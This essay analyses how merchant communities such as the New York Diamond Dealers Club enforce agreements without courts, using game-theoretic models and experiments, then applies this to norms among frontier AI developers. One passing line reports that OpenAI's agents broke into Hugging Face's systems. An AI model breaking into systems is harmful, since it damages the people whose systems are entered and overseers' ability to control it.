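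Bernstein puts more weight on the case where the buyer stays and the seller sues. A New York court could take up to three years to give judgment. In the meantime the seller might be unable to pay his own suppliers, and the court would not compensate him for the damage to his reputation. If a seller failed to deliver a rough stone, the profit the buyer lost would depend on the buyer's skill as a cutter and on whom he knew, and courts tend to reject such claims as speculative. The two could agree on damages in advance, but a court might strike out the clause as a penalty unless the figure looked like an honest estimate of the harm. Dealers can't easily estimate the harm, because it depends on what the victim later promises other people.

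### The New York Diamond Dealers Club

The most important American bourse, or diamond exchange, was the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members. Applicants needed two years in the trade. The club displayed an applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object. It then put him on probation for two years, during which the board could remove him for any reason. He paid $5,000 to join and $1,000 a year. In return, he could trade at any of the twenty bourses in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses.

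Members made binding deals by shaking hands and saying "mazel u'broche", a wish for luck and blessing. They were more formal when cheating would be hard to detect. If a buyer offered $500 a carat through a broker, the broker could tell the seller the offer was $400 and keep the difference. To prevent this, buyers often sealed the stone in an envelope, wrote the terms on the outside and signed across the seal. In the earlier model, the envelope raises q, the chance of catching a cheat.

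Every member agreed to take business disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, whom the members elected. A member who went to court instead risked a fine or expulsion, and the court would refuse to hear his case. Members filed about 150 complaints a year and settled most of them in a compulsory conciliation session, and thirty to forty went to judgment. The arbitrators had to rule within ten days of a hearing. They gave no reasons and could award any sum they thought right. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made him apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

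The club kept the dispute secret if the loser paid. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club hung his photograph in the clubroom with details of the judgment and informed every other bourse in the federation. The bourses had all agreed to enforce each other's judgments. The club did much the same job as the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, but its list of unpaid judgments was real and kept by the merchants themselves.

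Secrecy gave the loser a reason to pay, because he still had a good name to protect. But it also hid what the arbitrators had decided and why. A dealer once sold a stone without mentioning a new treatment that had made its flaws invisible to the naked eye. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, because a careful dealer would not have known to ask about it then. They meant to fine later offenders heavily, but they published no opinion, so dealers who heard about the small fine through gossip could easily conclude that concealing the treatment was a minor offence.

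The arbitrators used suspension more often than expulsion, because an expelled dealer has no further dealings with the club to lose and may as well sue it (the last-round problem). Sellers usually sold the biggest stones outside the club, at public auction, partly to reduce the risk that a buyer would default.

The club's power had limits. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press, though Bernstein says the members really objected to the price list he published. The club also sued him and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating the club. The club eventually readmitted him, and he became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein concludes that exclusion works only when the offence makes other dealers less willing to trade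 with the offender, and Rapaport had paid his debts. The club's failure to keep him out benefited outsiders, because price lists helped retailers see what wholesalers had paid and made the market more competitive.

### Efficient law, or family and faith

Bernstein argues that dealers keep their own legal system because it is faster, cheaper and more expert than the state's. They obey its judgments because cheating would forfeit their "reputation bond", the profit they expect from future deals. She thinks a small, close religious community may have been necessary to start such a system, but that it could then spread to a more diverse trade if news of people's conduct travelled easily. In 1992 the federation was considering an international database of judgments and a fax machine for every bourse.

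She supports this with a repeated game from the economist Robert Sugden. Let b be what a dealer gains when his partner is honest, and c what his own honesty costs him. Honest dealing earns each of them b − c, while a lone cheat gets b. T in the earlier formula is therefore b/(b − c), and the threshold (T − 1)/T becomes c/b. (Bernstein's article has b/c, which must be a slip, because it would require a probability above 1.) A dealer who isn't paid may default on his own debts and lose more than he was owed, which makes b large compared with c. Dealers' dependence on each other's payments therefore makes honesty easier to sustain, but it also means one default can cause several more.

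The value of a reputation bond depends on how long the dealer expects to stay in business. Suppose he makes $100,000 a year, could earn nothing elsewhere, and is holding $500,000 of stones he has not paid for. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, another twenty years in the trade are worth about $850,000 today, so he pays. If he has only five years left, they are worth about $380,000, and he would do better to leave the trade and keep the stones without paying.

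Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, explains that old dealers still pay because their children will inherit their businesses and reputations. If the dealer in the example cares about his family's income as much as his own, future business is worth $1 million to him even on his last day at work.

Many of the trade's brokers and cutters are ultra-Orthodox Jews, and Richman argues that they have a different reason not to flee. Taking part in their community matters to them above almost everything else, and a thief who fled would have to leave it. In the model, this lowers u, what a cheat can still enjoy after his partners stop dealing with him. The club could also call on rabbinical courts, which had the authority to ban someone from the community.

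The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Bernstein is right, many trades where people deal with each other regularly and transactions are standard could benefit from private courts, and strangers should be able to join once others can check their records. Richman expects a trade to abandon public courts only when those courts can't collect debts, which he thinks is rare. He expects newcomers to succeed if they come from communities with a similar hold over their members.

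The best test so far of Richman's prediction has been the arrival of Indian dealers, who made up about 2 per cent of the New York club in the late 1980s and about 15 per cent by 2006. They came disproportionately from the Palanpuri Jains, a small religious minority with a tradition of family businesses. This fits the prediction, since good information alone should have let in a wider range of people. *Precious Resolution* (2017), an interview study, also describes Jain diamond merchants' use of arbitration within their own community. But the Palanpuris also had cheap labour and a centuries-old skill in cutting stones, which might have brought them into the trade whatever their community was like.

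Bernstein's interviews support part of Richman's case. Dealers insisted that they offered the same terms to members and non-members, even though non-members had no right to use the club's arbitration. If so, the private court's speed and expertise can't explain why people trusted each other. Bernstein herself concluded that dealers kept their word mainly because they feared for their reputations, so she and Richman disagree less on this point than he suggests. But the dealers may have exaggerated, since some left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it offered no arbitration.

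### What the public courts still did

New York courts enforced club members' promise to arbitrate. They could also confirm an arbitration judgment, which made it as binding as a court's own. Winners seldom asked for this, because most losers paid what they owed to avoid the publicity. Judges did not review the arbitrators' reasoning, but they required a fair procedure. In 1984 a court sent one dispute to an independent arbitrator after a letter circulated in the mostly Jewish club accusing the plaintiff of sympathizing with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

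The club relied more on the courts after the Rapaport affair. Because it feared further lawsuits and another federal investigation, it began waiting for a court to confirm a judgment before expelling a member who refused to pay. According to *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust*, Richman has since argued that the law should tolerate some boycotts where public courts fail.

Judgments against foreign dealers could also end up in court. The trade news site IDEX Online reports that a New York member asked the state's Supreme Court to confirm a judgment, while two Israeli dealers asked it to set the same judgment aside. In what appears to be the same dispute, the site reports that one Israeli complained that the arbitrators had ruled against him in his absence and that he found out twelve days later, on 18 March 2008.

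Banks had no reason to respect the dealers' preference for secrecy, and they used ordinary loan contracts. The club's rules required a bankrupt dealer to repay fellow dealers in full, but bankruptcy law still applied and could conflict with those rules. By custom, a dealer who gave stones to a colleague to sell still owned them. But if the colleague went bankrupt, courts generally treated the stones as the colleague's and let his creditors have them. Dealers therefore began to write formal consignment agreements for some of these deals.

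A dealer's standing among his colleagues does not protect him from a bank either. Globes' *Receivership order against diamond dealer Schwartz* reports that Bank Leumi planned to foreclose on the Tel Aviv home of Uri Schwartz, a former president of the Israel Diamond Manufacturers Association, whose debts were estimated at 78.2 million shekels.

Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, classifies private legal systems like the dealers' as order without law, because social pressure rather than the state makes people pay. That describes most cases in the New York club well. But the club also needed the public courts to turn away members' lawsuits and, later, to approve its most severe penalty, so the club is poor evidence of what dealers would do without a state.

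### The loss of trust

By 2017 the system was in serious trouble. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) writes that merchants had come to trust each other less in recent years and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Several changes in the trade help explain this.

De Beers had lost much of its power. It controlled 80 to 90 per cent of production from 1929 to the end of the century, according to a reader's summary of Richman's *Stateless Commerce* (2017), but Richman put its share at about 65 per cent by 2006. *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Todays Diamond Industry* attributes the decline to changed relations with Russian and Australian producers, new mines in Canada and political events in Africa.

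The decline mattered because De Beers had used its control of supply to keep order. It watched how sightholders behaved and gave better stones to those who followed its rules. Because dealers in new cutting centres needed its diamonds, De Beers was also able to help the federation persuade them to set up bourses and accept arbitration. Although the dealers had no sovereign in Hobbes's sense, their dominant supplier could withhold diamonds from anyone who broke the rules.

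De Beers also began to favour fewer, larger customers. Its new sales policy, Supplier of Choice, officially started in about 2003, judging by IDEX Online's *Looking Back At the Future* (2006). The number of sightholders had fallen to roughly 100 by 2008. A Bank Leumi executive told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that the policy had sped up a consolidation already under way. He was sure that some middlemen would survive, but not many.

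Meanwhile, cutting moved to India. By 2008, according to Richman, Indian workers polished nine out of ten diamonds sold each year, in thousands of factories that employed over 700,000 people. Antwerp had a large Indian community, and Israel's cutting industry was shrinking. Indian dealers had entered the trade on a large scale in the 1980s, long before the loss of trust that Richman describes, so greater diversity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

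The trade then lost much of its credit. In December 2012 the Dutch bank ABN Amro seized $150 million of diamonds from Ashit Mehta's company without warning, as Biesheuvel and Wild (2017), in *Diamond Dealers Cling to the Old Days*, recount. Rapaport's *Credit Crunch*, from the company that publishes the price list, records the main departures:

- In 2014 the Antwerp Diamond Bank, with a portfolio of about $1.5 billion, decided to close after more than 80 years in the trade.
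- In the same year Bank Leumi stopped lending to the American diamond business.
- In June 2016 Standard Chartered closed its diamond financing arm, worth about $2 billion.

Banks lent less partly because of new banking rules after the financial crisis, according to Rapaport. They also had commercial reasons, as the head of the diamond company Lazare Kaplan acknowledged in a speech reported in Mining Weekly's *Lack of credit financing stymies diamond sector development*. Dealers who had borrowed from banks and lent to their customers now had less to lend.

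Dealers had also become less willing to let their colleagues decide large disputes. In April 2017 the Israel Diamond Exchange broke with 80 years of tradition by bringing in a retired district court judge for cases involving $400,000 or more, according to National Jeweler's *Retired Judge Now to Settle Disputes at Diamond Exchange* (2017). The exchange still kept its disputes private. Bernstein had reported similar worries in 1992 among younger officials, who feared that unexplained and unpredictable decisions would make the system look arbitrary.

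The earlier example shows how a shrinking trade can undermine honesty even when families and communities stay the same. If the dealer's profit falls from $100,000 to $40,000 a year, the business is worth only $400,000 to his family, even if they keep it for ever. That is less than the $500,000 of stones he has not paid for. No published figures show how far ordinary dealers' profits fell, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The evidence also suggests that faster communication is not enough to maintain trust. Dealers in 2017 could hear about a default much sooner than in the age of the fax, yet they trusted each other less.

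Business has remained weak since then, and De Beers's revenue fell by 23 per cent in 2024, according to National Jeweler. Large disputes over diamonds still reach the public courts. One claim for 50 million shekels, over a share in diamond deals, appears in Afik Law's *Caso Civil (Tel Aviv) 75948-12-20 Shabtai Alon contra Michael Mirilashvili* (2026), although the parties may not all have belonged to the bourse.

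Cotton merchants have kept their private arbitration. In a 2001 study, Bernstein found that the American cotton trade had almost entirely opted out of the public legal system. Merchants and mills made most of their contracts under the trade's own rules and took disputes to its tribunals. No single religious community held this trade together, which supports her view that private courts can be worth having for their speed and expertise.

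Cotton fits less well with Richman's argument in *Norms and Law* that private legal systems generally exist to make people pay. At 70 cents a pound, a million dollars' worth of cotton weighs about 650 tonnes, so a merchant can't slip abroad with it. If he ignored the arbitrators, a court would have a reasonable chance of finding something to seize. Cotton arbitrators therefore mainly have to settle disputes, whereas diamond arbitrators also have to get money from people who could vanish. Richman's explanation seems better for diamonds and Bernstein's for cotton.

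## What growth and diversity do to informal enforcement

Several changes can weaken a group's norms at once, as the diamond trade shows. An assessor who wants to know whether growth is weakening the norms has to separate four changes that often happen together.

| What changes | Why cheating becomes more tempting | What an observer sees first |
|---|---|---|
| News of a breach travels less far | Fewer of a cheat's later partners know to punish him | Members give credit to someone without knowing that he has cheated others |
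| Each pair meets less often | The next round is further away, so d is lower between any two members | Members stop running up favours and settle each deal at once |
| Exclusion hurts less | A cheat can find other partners, so u is higher | Everyone knows who cheated, but he carries on trading |
| Members disagree about what counts as a breach | Members punish people who thought they were keeping the norm, so honesty is worth less | The accused admits what he did but denies that it was wrong |

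The early signs matter because they help show which remedy is needed. Better records help members who would otherwise trust a cheat by mistake, but they would not have helped against Frank Ellis, the newcomer to Shasta County, because his neighbours already knew what he was doing. The last two changes can also affect a group as small as the frontier AI developers.

### Punishment by contagion

Suppose members of a group meet at random, can't identify their partners and know only what happens in their own deals. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) explains how such a group can still cooperate. Each member is honest until he meets a cheat, and from then on he cheats everyone. Cheating therefore spreads from member to member until it harms whoever started it.

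Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, calculate how patient people must be for this to work in a group of four. In the notation used earlier, T is 4/3. A cheat earns T at once, and he and his victim are now both cheating. In the next round he has a two-in-three chance of meeting someone who is still honest. If he does, he earns T again, his victim infects the fourth member, and nobody earns anything afterwards. If he meets his victim instead, he earns nothing and is in the same position a round later. The value of that position, W, is

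W = (2/3)T + (1/3)dW, so W = 2T/(3 − d).

Honesty pays if 1/(1 − d) ≥ T + dW. With T = 4/3, d must be at least 0.443.

If everyone saw every breach and stopped cooperating at once, a d of 0.25 would be enough, however large the group. If partners could recognise each other but only the victim punished the cheat, d would have to be 0.5. In a group of n members, this last threshold is

d ≥ (T − 1)(n − 1)/[1 + (T − 1)(n − 1)].

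It rises to 0.81 for 14 members and 0.97 for 100, because the cheat meets his victim less and less often.

These thresholds don't show that victims may be unwilling to spread the contagion. Someone who meets the first cheat can guess that few others are cheating yet. If he cheats in turn, he speeds up the collapse of a system he benefits from, so he may prefer to accept his loss and stay honest. If victims do this, cheats have less to fear. Kandori's solution works only if L, the loss from being honest with a cheat, is large enough to make victims defend themselves. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that L has to become implausibly large as the group grows. A single mistake also eventually destroys all cooperation.

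The economist Glenn Ellison partly solved both problems in 1994. He added a random signal that everybody can see, like a public coin toss, and after some outcomes members forgive everything and start again. The collapse then does less damage, so victims have less reason to slow it down. Cooperation can survive for any values of T and L if members are patient enough, and it can also survive occasional mistakes.

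An amnesty doesn't help against somebody who always cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that one such person destroys cooperation based on contagion when the other members are patient. If each member has a probability ε of being such a person, the best size for an anonymous group is on the order of 1/ε. When ε is 1 per cent, a group of 10 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no constant cheats, but a group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance and a group of 300 a 5 per cent chance. The problem largely disappears if members can recognise each other, because they can refuse to cooperate with the cheat and carry on cooperating with everyone else.

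### Why a medium-sized group can do worst

Most groups are neither fully informed nor completely anonymous. In a model by the economist Avinash Dixit (2003), traders are spread around a circle, at distances that may be geographic, economic or social. They mostly meet people close to them, and news of cheating also tends to stay local. Honest trade with distant people is worth more than with those nearby.

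Dixit gives the formulas in a lecture, *Economic Governance 2* (2007). Let S be the distance to the far side of the circle, and X the greatest distance over which people trade honestly. The chance of meeting someone falls with distance at a rate α, and the gain from honest trade rises at a rate θ, which is smaller than α. The average gain from honesty is then

V = [α/(α − θ)] × [1 − e^(−(α − θ)X)]/[1 − e^(−αS)].

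In this example, α = 1, θ = 0.5, and outside enforcement makes everyone honest but costs each trader 0.7. The values of X in the table are assumptions that follow the pattern Dixit describes, and the gains come from the formula.

| Size of the world, S | Reach of honesty without outside enforcement, X | Gain without outside enforcement | Gain with outside enforcement, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
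| 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.29 |

The smallest world does best by enforcing its own norms, and the largest by paying for outside enforcement. The world of size 4 does worst, even under the better system, because it is too big for enforcing its own norms and too small to get full value from outside enforcement. With these numbers, even an infinitely large world would gain only 1.30, which is less than the smallest world gains without outside enforcement.

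People trade honestly over shorter distances as the world grows because news of cheating is less likely to reach their other trading partners. In a small circle, the most distant trader to your left is also the most distant trader to your right. In a larger circle they are different people, and if you cheat one, the other may never hear of it. You also risk losing valuable trade with the people between them, which gives you a reason to be honest, but Dixit's calculations suggest that the loss of information usually matters more.

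The model has only two rounds and compares worlds of different sizes. It doesn't follow one group as it grows, so it can't show how a group would move from norms to formal enforcement, or whether the group would stall before getting there.

### Strangers in the laboratory

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* explains that, in theory, exclusion can keep order in small groups and contagion can keep order in large ones. The theory doesn't establish whether people actually behave this way.

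Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran 28 sessions in which 344 students played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and L = 1. After each round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing. Some students kept the same partner throughout a game, while others got a random, anonymous partner every round. In theory, contagion could have sustained full cooperation even among the strangers, since it works at these values in groups of up to 30.

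In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, students in groups of 14 cooperated 54.9 per cent of the time when they had fixed partners and 7.5 per cent when their partners changed. Both had started at similar levels, 48 and 43 per cent in the first round. Groups of six did not do statistically significantly better than groups of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched students from fixed to changing partners partway through a session, cooperation collapsed at once, and it recovered just as quickly after the opposite switch.

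Many of the students seem to have been willing to cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single game before they would do so themselves. Between half and nearly four-fifths, depending on the session, gave a number rather than refusing outright to cooperate. But in the repeated games that followed, too few others cooperated, and the overall cooperation rate in these groups was only about 4 per cent.

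Camera and Casari found more cooperation among 160 students in groups of four, who cooperated 59.5 per cent of the time even though they were anonymous strangers. Cheating was less tempting than in Duffy and Ochs's experiment, because T was 4/3 and the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing. In additional sessions with groups of 14, students cooperated only 23.6 per cent of the time. The larger groups had less practice, because they played one game rather than five. But the groups of four cooperated 55.2 per cent of the time in their first two games, so group size probably explains most of the difference.

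More information helped only when it identified who had done what. Cooperation stayed at 58.6 per cent when students saw what everybody in their group had done but not who had done it, and rose to 81.5 per cent when they saw each person's full history. When Duffy and Ochs told students only what their anonymous partner had done in the previous round, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. Nobody can tell from one move whether a person was cheating or punishing a cheat, the difficulty that Milgrom and colleagues raised about medieval merchants.

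Camera and Casari found, however, that students tended to punish those who had cheated them personally and to disregard what their partners had done to others, so named histories may not have worked by giving people a reputation. Punishing only personal wrongs is enough to sustain honesty in a group of four, because each pair meets every third round on average. By the formula above, it could do so at these payoffs in groups of up to 58.

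Camera and Casari also let some anonymous students pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner. Cooperation rose to 74.2 per cent, although a purely selfish player would never pay for this. Students who had cooperated with a cheat and then fined him cooperated in the next round 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for those who didn't fine him. Perhaps the more cooperative students were also more willing to impose fines, but the result suggests that a penalty aimed at the cheat can stop one breach from spreading. The fines were expensive, though, and these groups achieved only 65 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 82 per cent for groups with named histories.

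Camera later observed that in experiments of this kind, partners often reach full cooperation and strangers do not. In most real groups, people change partners but not after every deal, a case that Camera and Gioffré (2024) analyse. Unlike these students, real groups can also talk, write rules and choose their members.

### Size and closeness in real communities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pasture or irrigation water. The ones that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, members who monitored each other, and penalties that started small. Like Ellison's amnesty, small first penalties keep one mistake from ending cooperation. Larger systems often consisted of small groups nested within larger ones. Dixit cites Ostrom's cases as evidence that self-enforcement weakens as groups grow.

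Scholars disagree about how much group size matters. Sagy notes in *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* that Ellickson disregarded it, while Richard Schwartz considered it important after studying two Israeli farming settlements in the 1950s. Schwartz also thought equality made informal sanctions effective in the collective settlement, because members of the same status could learn from each other's punishments. If he was right, diversity could weaken a norm even where everybody hears about every breach, because people may not take a penalty as a warning if they think it applies only to a different kind of person.

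Close ties don't guarantee informal order. The anthropologist Max Gluckman found that the Lozi of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, had lasting social, political and economic ties with each other but still took their disputes to court.

Informal enforcement can also work in an intermediate-knit group, where most members are strangers but each has a few companions whose opinion matters to him. A commuter may never again see the strangers in a queue, but if he is travelling with colleagues, he may wait his turn because they would think less of him if he pushed in. The norm then depends on whether his companions disapprove of cheating outsiders. The New York diamond trade may have coped with religious diversity in a similar way, since Richman's account suggests that Jewish and Jain dealers each answered to their own community.

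### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy for poor information is a record-keeper. Kandori also showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes according to fixed rules. But a cheat may bribe whoever keeps the labels, a problem that Milgrom and colleagues left unsolved.

Dixit's answer is to pay the record-keeper enough to keep him honest. Suppose each round of honest trade is worth 1, mutual cheating 0, and cheating an honest partner T. Let r be the rate at which people discount the next round, including the chance that they drop out. The fee per round must be at least r(T − 1), or the record-keeper will sell permission to cheat, and at most 1 − r(T − 1), or his customers will do better by cheating. With r = 0.1 and T = 2, any fee from 0.1 to 0.9 works. With T = 7, the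 fee would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so no fee works.

Membership rules keep a group close-knit by keeping people out. In the diamond trade, according to Richman, they restricted entry mostly to people with family or ethnic connections, which deprived it of enterprising newcomers and the competition they bring. He adds that such networks can still do well in international trade, where contracts are hard to enforce anyway. Sagy argues that if members can't easily leave, powerful ones can impose rules that suit themselves.

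A federation lets a group grow without every member having to know every other. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models small markets, each with a monitor who detects cheating and tells the other monitors. The diamond bourses did something similar. After studying more than 200 letters from the Maghribi traders, Bernstein (2019) argues in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* that close clusters of merchants, linked by a few people with contacts elsewhere, could have enforced agreements over long distances even when information was unreliable. But a federation depends on local monitors reporting their own members, which can fail, as it did when the Champagne wardens asked Florence to pursue a debt.

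Formal law costs a lot to set up, but informal enforcement relies on monitoring and spreading news, which get more expensive with each additional trader. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* explains that law therefore becomes more efficient once a community is large enough.

Improving the law gradually can also weaken norms that already work. Dixit points out that a cheat has less to lose if he can fall back on contracts that a court will enforce, which means a higher u in the earlier model. In the example where u was half the income from honest dealing, the required discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.67. A group whose members have discount factors between those values would lose its informal order and earn only half as much under court-enforced contracts.

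## How closely frontier AI developers are tied

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Each knows who the others are and expects to compete with them for years, so they avoid the problems of a large, anonymous group. But Frank Ellis knew his neighbours in Shasta County too, and that wasn't enough to restrain him because he didn't need them. Whether AI developers could keep order among themselves depends partly on how much they need each other.

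### Who belongs to the group

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its figures from May 2026 include these models:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
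| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

A cutoff five points below the top score includes four American companies, and a cutoff ten points below adds three Chinese ones. The scores aren't precise enough to justify either cutoff, since Epoch's margins of error for Muse Spark and Kimi K2.6 overlap.

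Scores are also a poor guide to what a company could do next. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scored two or three points lower than OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later. But Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. A company with those resources belongs in the group even when its latest model is not among the best.

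The useful test for an assessor is whether a developer could defeat the norm by itself, which depends on the norm. A norm about how fast to automate AI research mainly concerns the companies that could lead that race, which at the end of 2026 probably means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A norm against releasing models that can break into computers also has to cover the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) also counts France's Mistral, Europe's leading developer, and Canada's Cohere as frontier labs, though neither is usually among the world's leaders.

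Unlike the New York diamond club, the existing developers can't keep anyone out. A new AI company needs only talent and a great deal of money. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, according to Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. But well-known researchers can raise large sums. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion in his new company's first funding round.

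### Developers a few months behind

Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in 2026 that the previous model, GLM-5.2, trailed by four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These figures are approximate, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research,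 points out that Epoch and CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

Suppose the five American companies agree not to release any model that can do some dangerous thing. If the open-weight developers don't join them, anyone will be able to download such a model roughly four months after the leaders could have released one, or six or seven months if the danger is hacking. That delay could give software companies time to fix their products. But an open-weight developer can't take back a release it regrets, because other people already have copies.

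A norm against building more capable models would be harder to keep. If the leaders stopped for a year and the developers behind them carried on at the same pace, those developers would catch up after four months and be eight months ahead by the end. They might slow down, however, because some of them learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Nobody knows how much a pause by the leaders would slow the developers that depend on distillation.

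The companies also disagree about whether releasing powerful open-weight models is wrong. In summer 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending such models (Willison 2026), although Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. Supporters of open models can point to their defensive uses. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer that believes releasing open models makes people safer will not think it deserves a penalty for doing so.

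### People who change companies

People from one of these companies founded several of the others. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two other OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, now work at the newer companies Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop.

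Researchers also move directly between rivals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki used only public information, so it may have missed some people. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, within a day of each other.

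Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. Anthropic has therefore probably learned more about its rivals from recruits than they have about Anthropic.

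People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, left on 30 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Within days she announced that she would lead product management for OpenAI's core products, which include Claude Code's main competitor. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* says that she and Claude Code's creator had also left for the start-up Cursor in 2025 and soon returned.

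California law makes such moves easy. Its courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after they leave. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology district around Boston, because Massachusetts courts enforced the clauses and so kept engineers from taking their knowledge to other companies. Californian employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but proving that someone used a secret is much harder than proving that she changed jobs. English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, which affects DeepMind's staff in London.

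#### How mobility could strengthen norms

A researcher who changes jobs knows how carefully her old employer tested its models and whether managers listened to bad news. Confidentiality agreements limit what she can say, but some of what she knows will reach her new colleagues. In the earlier model, that raises q, the chance of catching a cheat.

An employee also has her own reputation to protect. If other labs would hesitate to hire someone who had hidden a dangerous test result, she has a reason to refuse when a manager asks her to hide one. People who move between labs may also bring their standards of good practice with them, as doctors do when they change hospitals.

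The second of these effects is probably weak while talent is so scarce. According to OODA Loop, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at rival labs in 2025. Someone with a rare skill would probably still find work despite a poor safety record, so u, the income available after exclusion, is high.

#### How mobility could weaken them

Because staff can take secrets to a rival, companies have a reason to tell them and the public less. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring employees to obtain trade secrets. Nolan reports that DeepMind had by then introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, to stop competitors benefiting. Its researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products, the kind of information other developers would need to enforce a safety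 norm. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may also have driven staff away.

Mobility also lets people who object to a company's conduct leave instead of fighting to change it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Outsiders might never have heard his criticism had he stayed, but his departure also left OpenAI with one fewer senior critic. If enough such people gather at one company, its rivals will have fewer employees who would notice a breach or object to it.

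Employees who change companies probably spread techniques more reliably than news of misconduct, because the new employer is paying for the techniques. DeepMind's loss of staff shows that employees can hurt a company by leaving, but the current and former employees Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on better offers, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. A company will not fear losing staff over a safety breach if employees mostly leave for other reasons.

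### Conferences, suppliers and the Frontier Model Forum

Researchers from rival companies present papers at the same conferences, such as NeurIPS, and review each other's work. AI safety researchers form a smaller circle, and many of them have worked together before. Researchers therefore have professional peers outside their own company whose opinion may matter to them more than their employer's.

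Some of the companies also have money at stake in each other. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it computing power. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power too, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers. In principle, a supplier could discipline its customers as De Beers once did. But Nvidia and the cloud companies earn more when their customers train larger models, and Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares if it punished the company.

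The Frontier Model Forum is the group's nearest equivalent to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It holds workshops, publishes guidance on managing risks and has supported outside safety research through a fund that began with $10 million. Its members have also agreed to share some information about threats.

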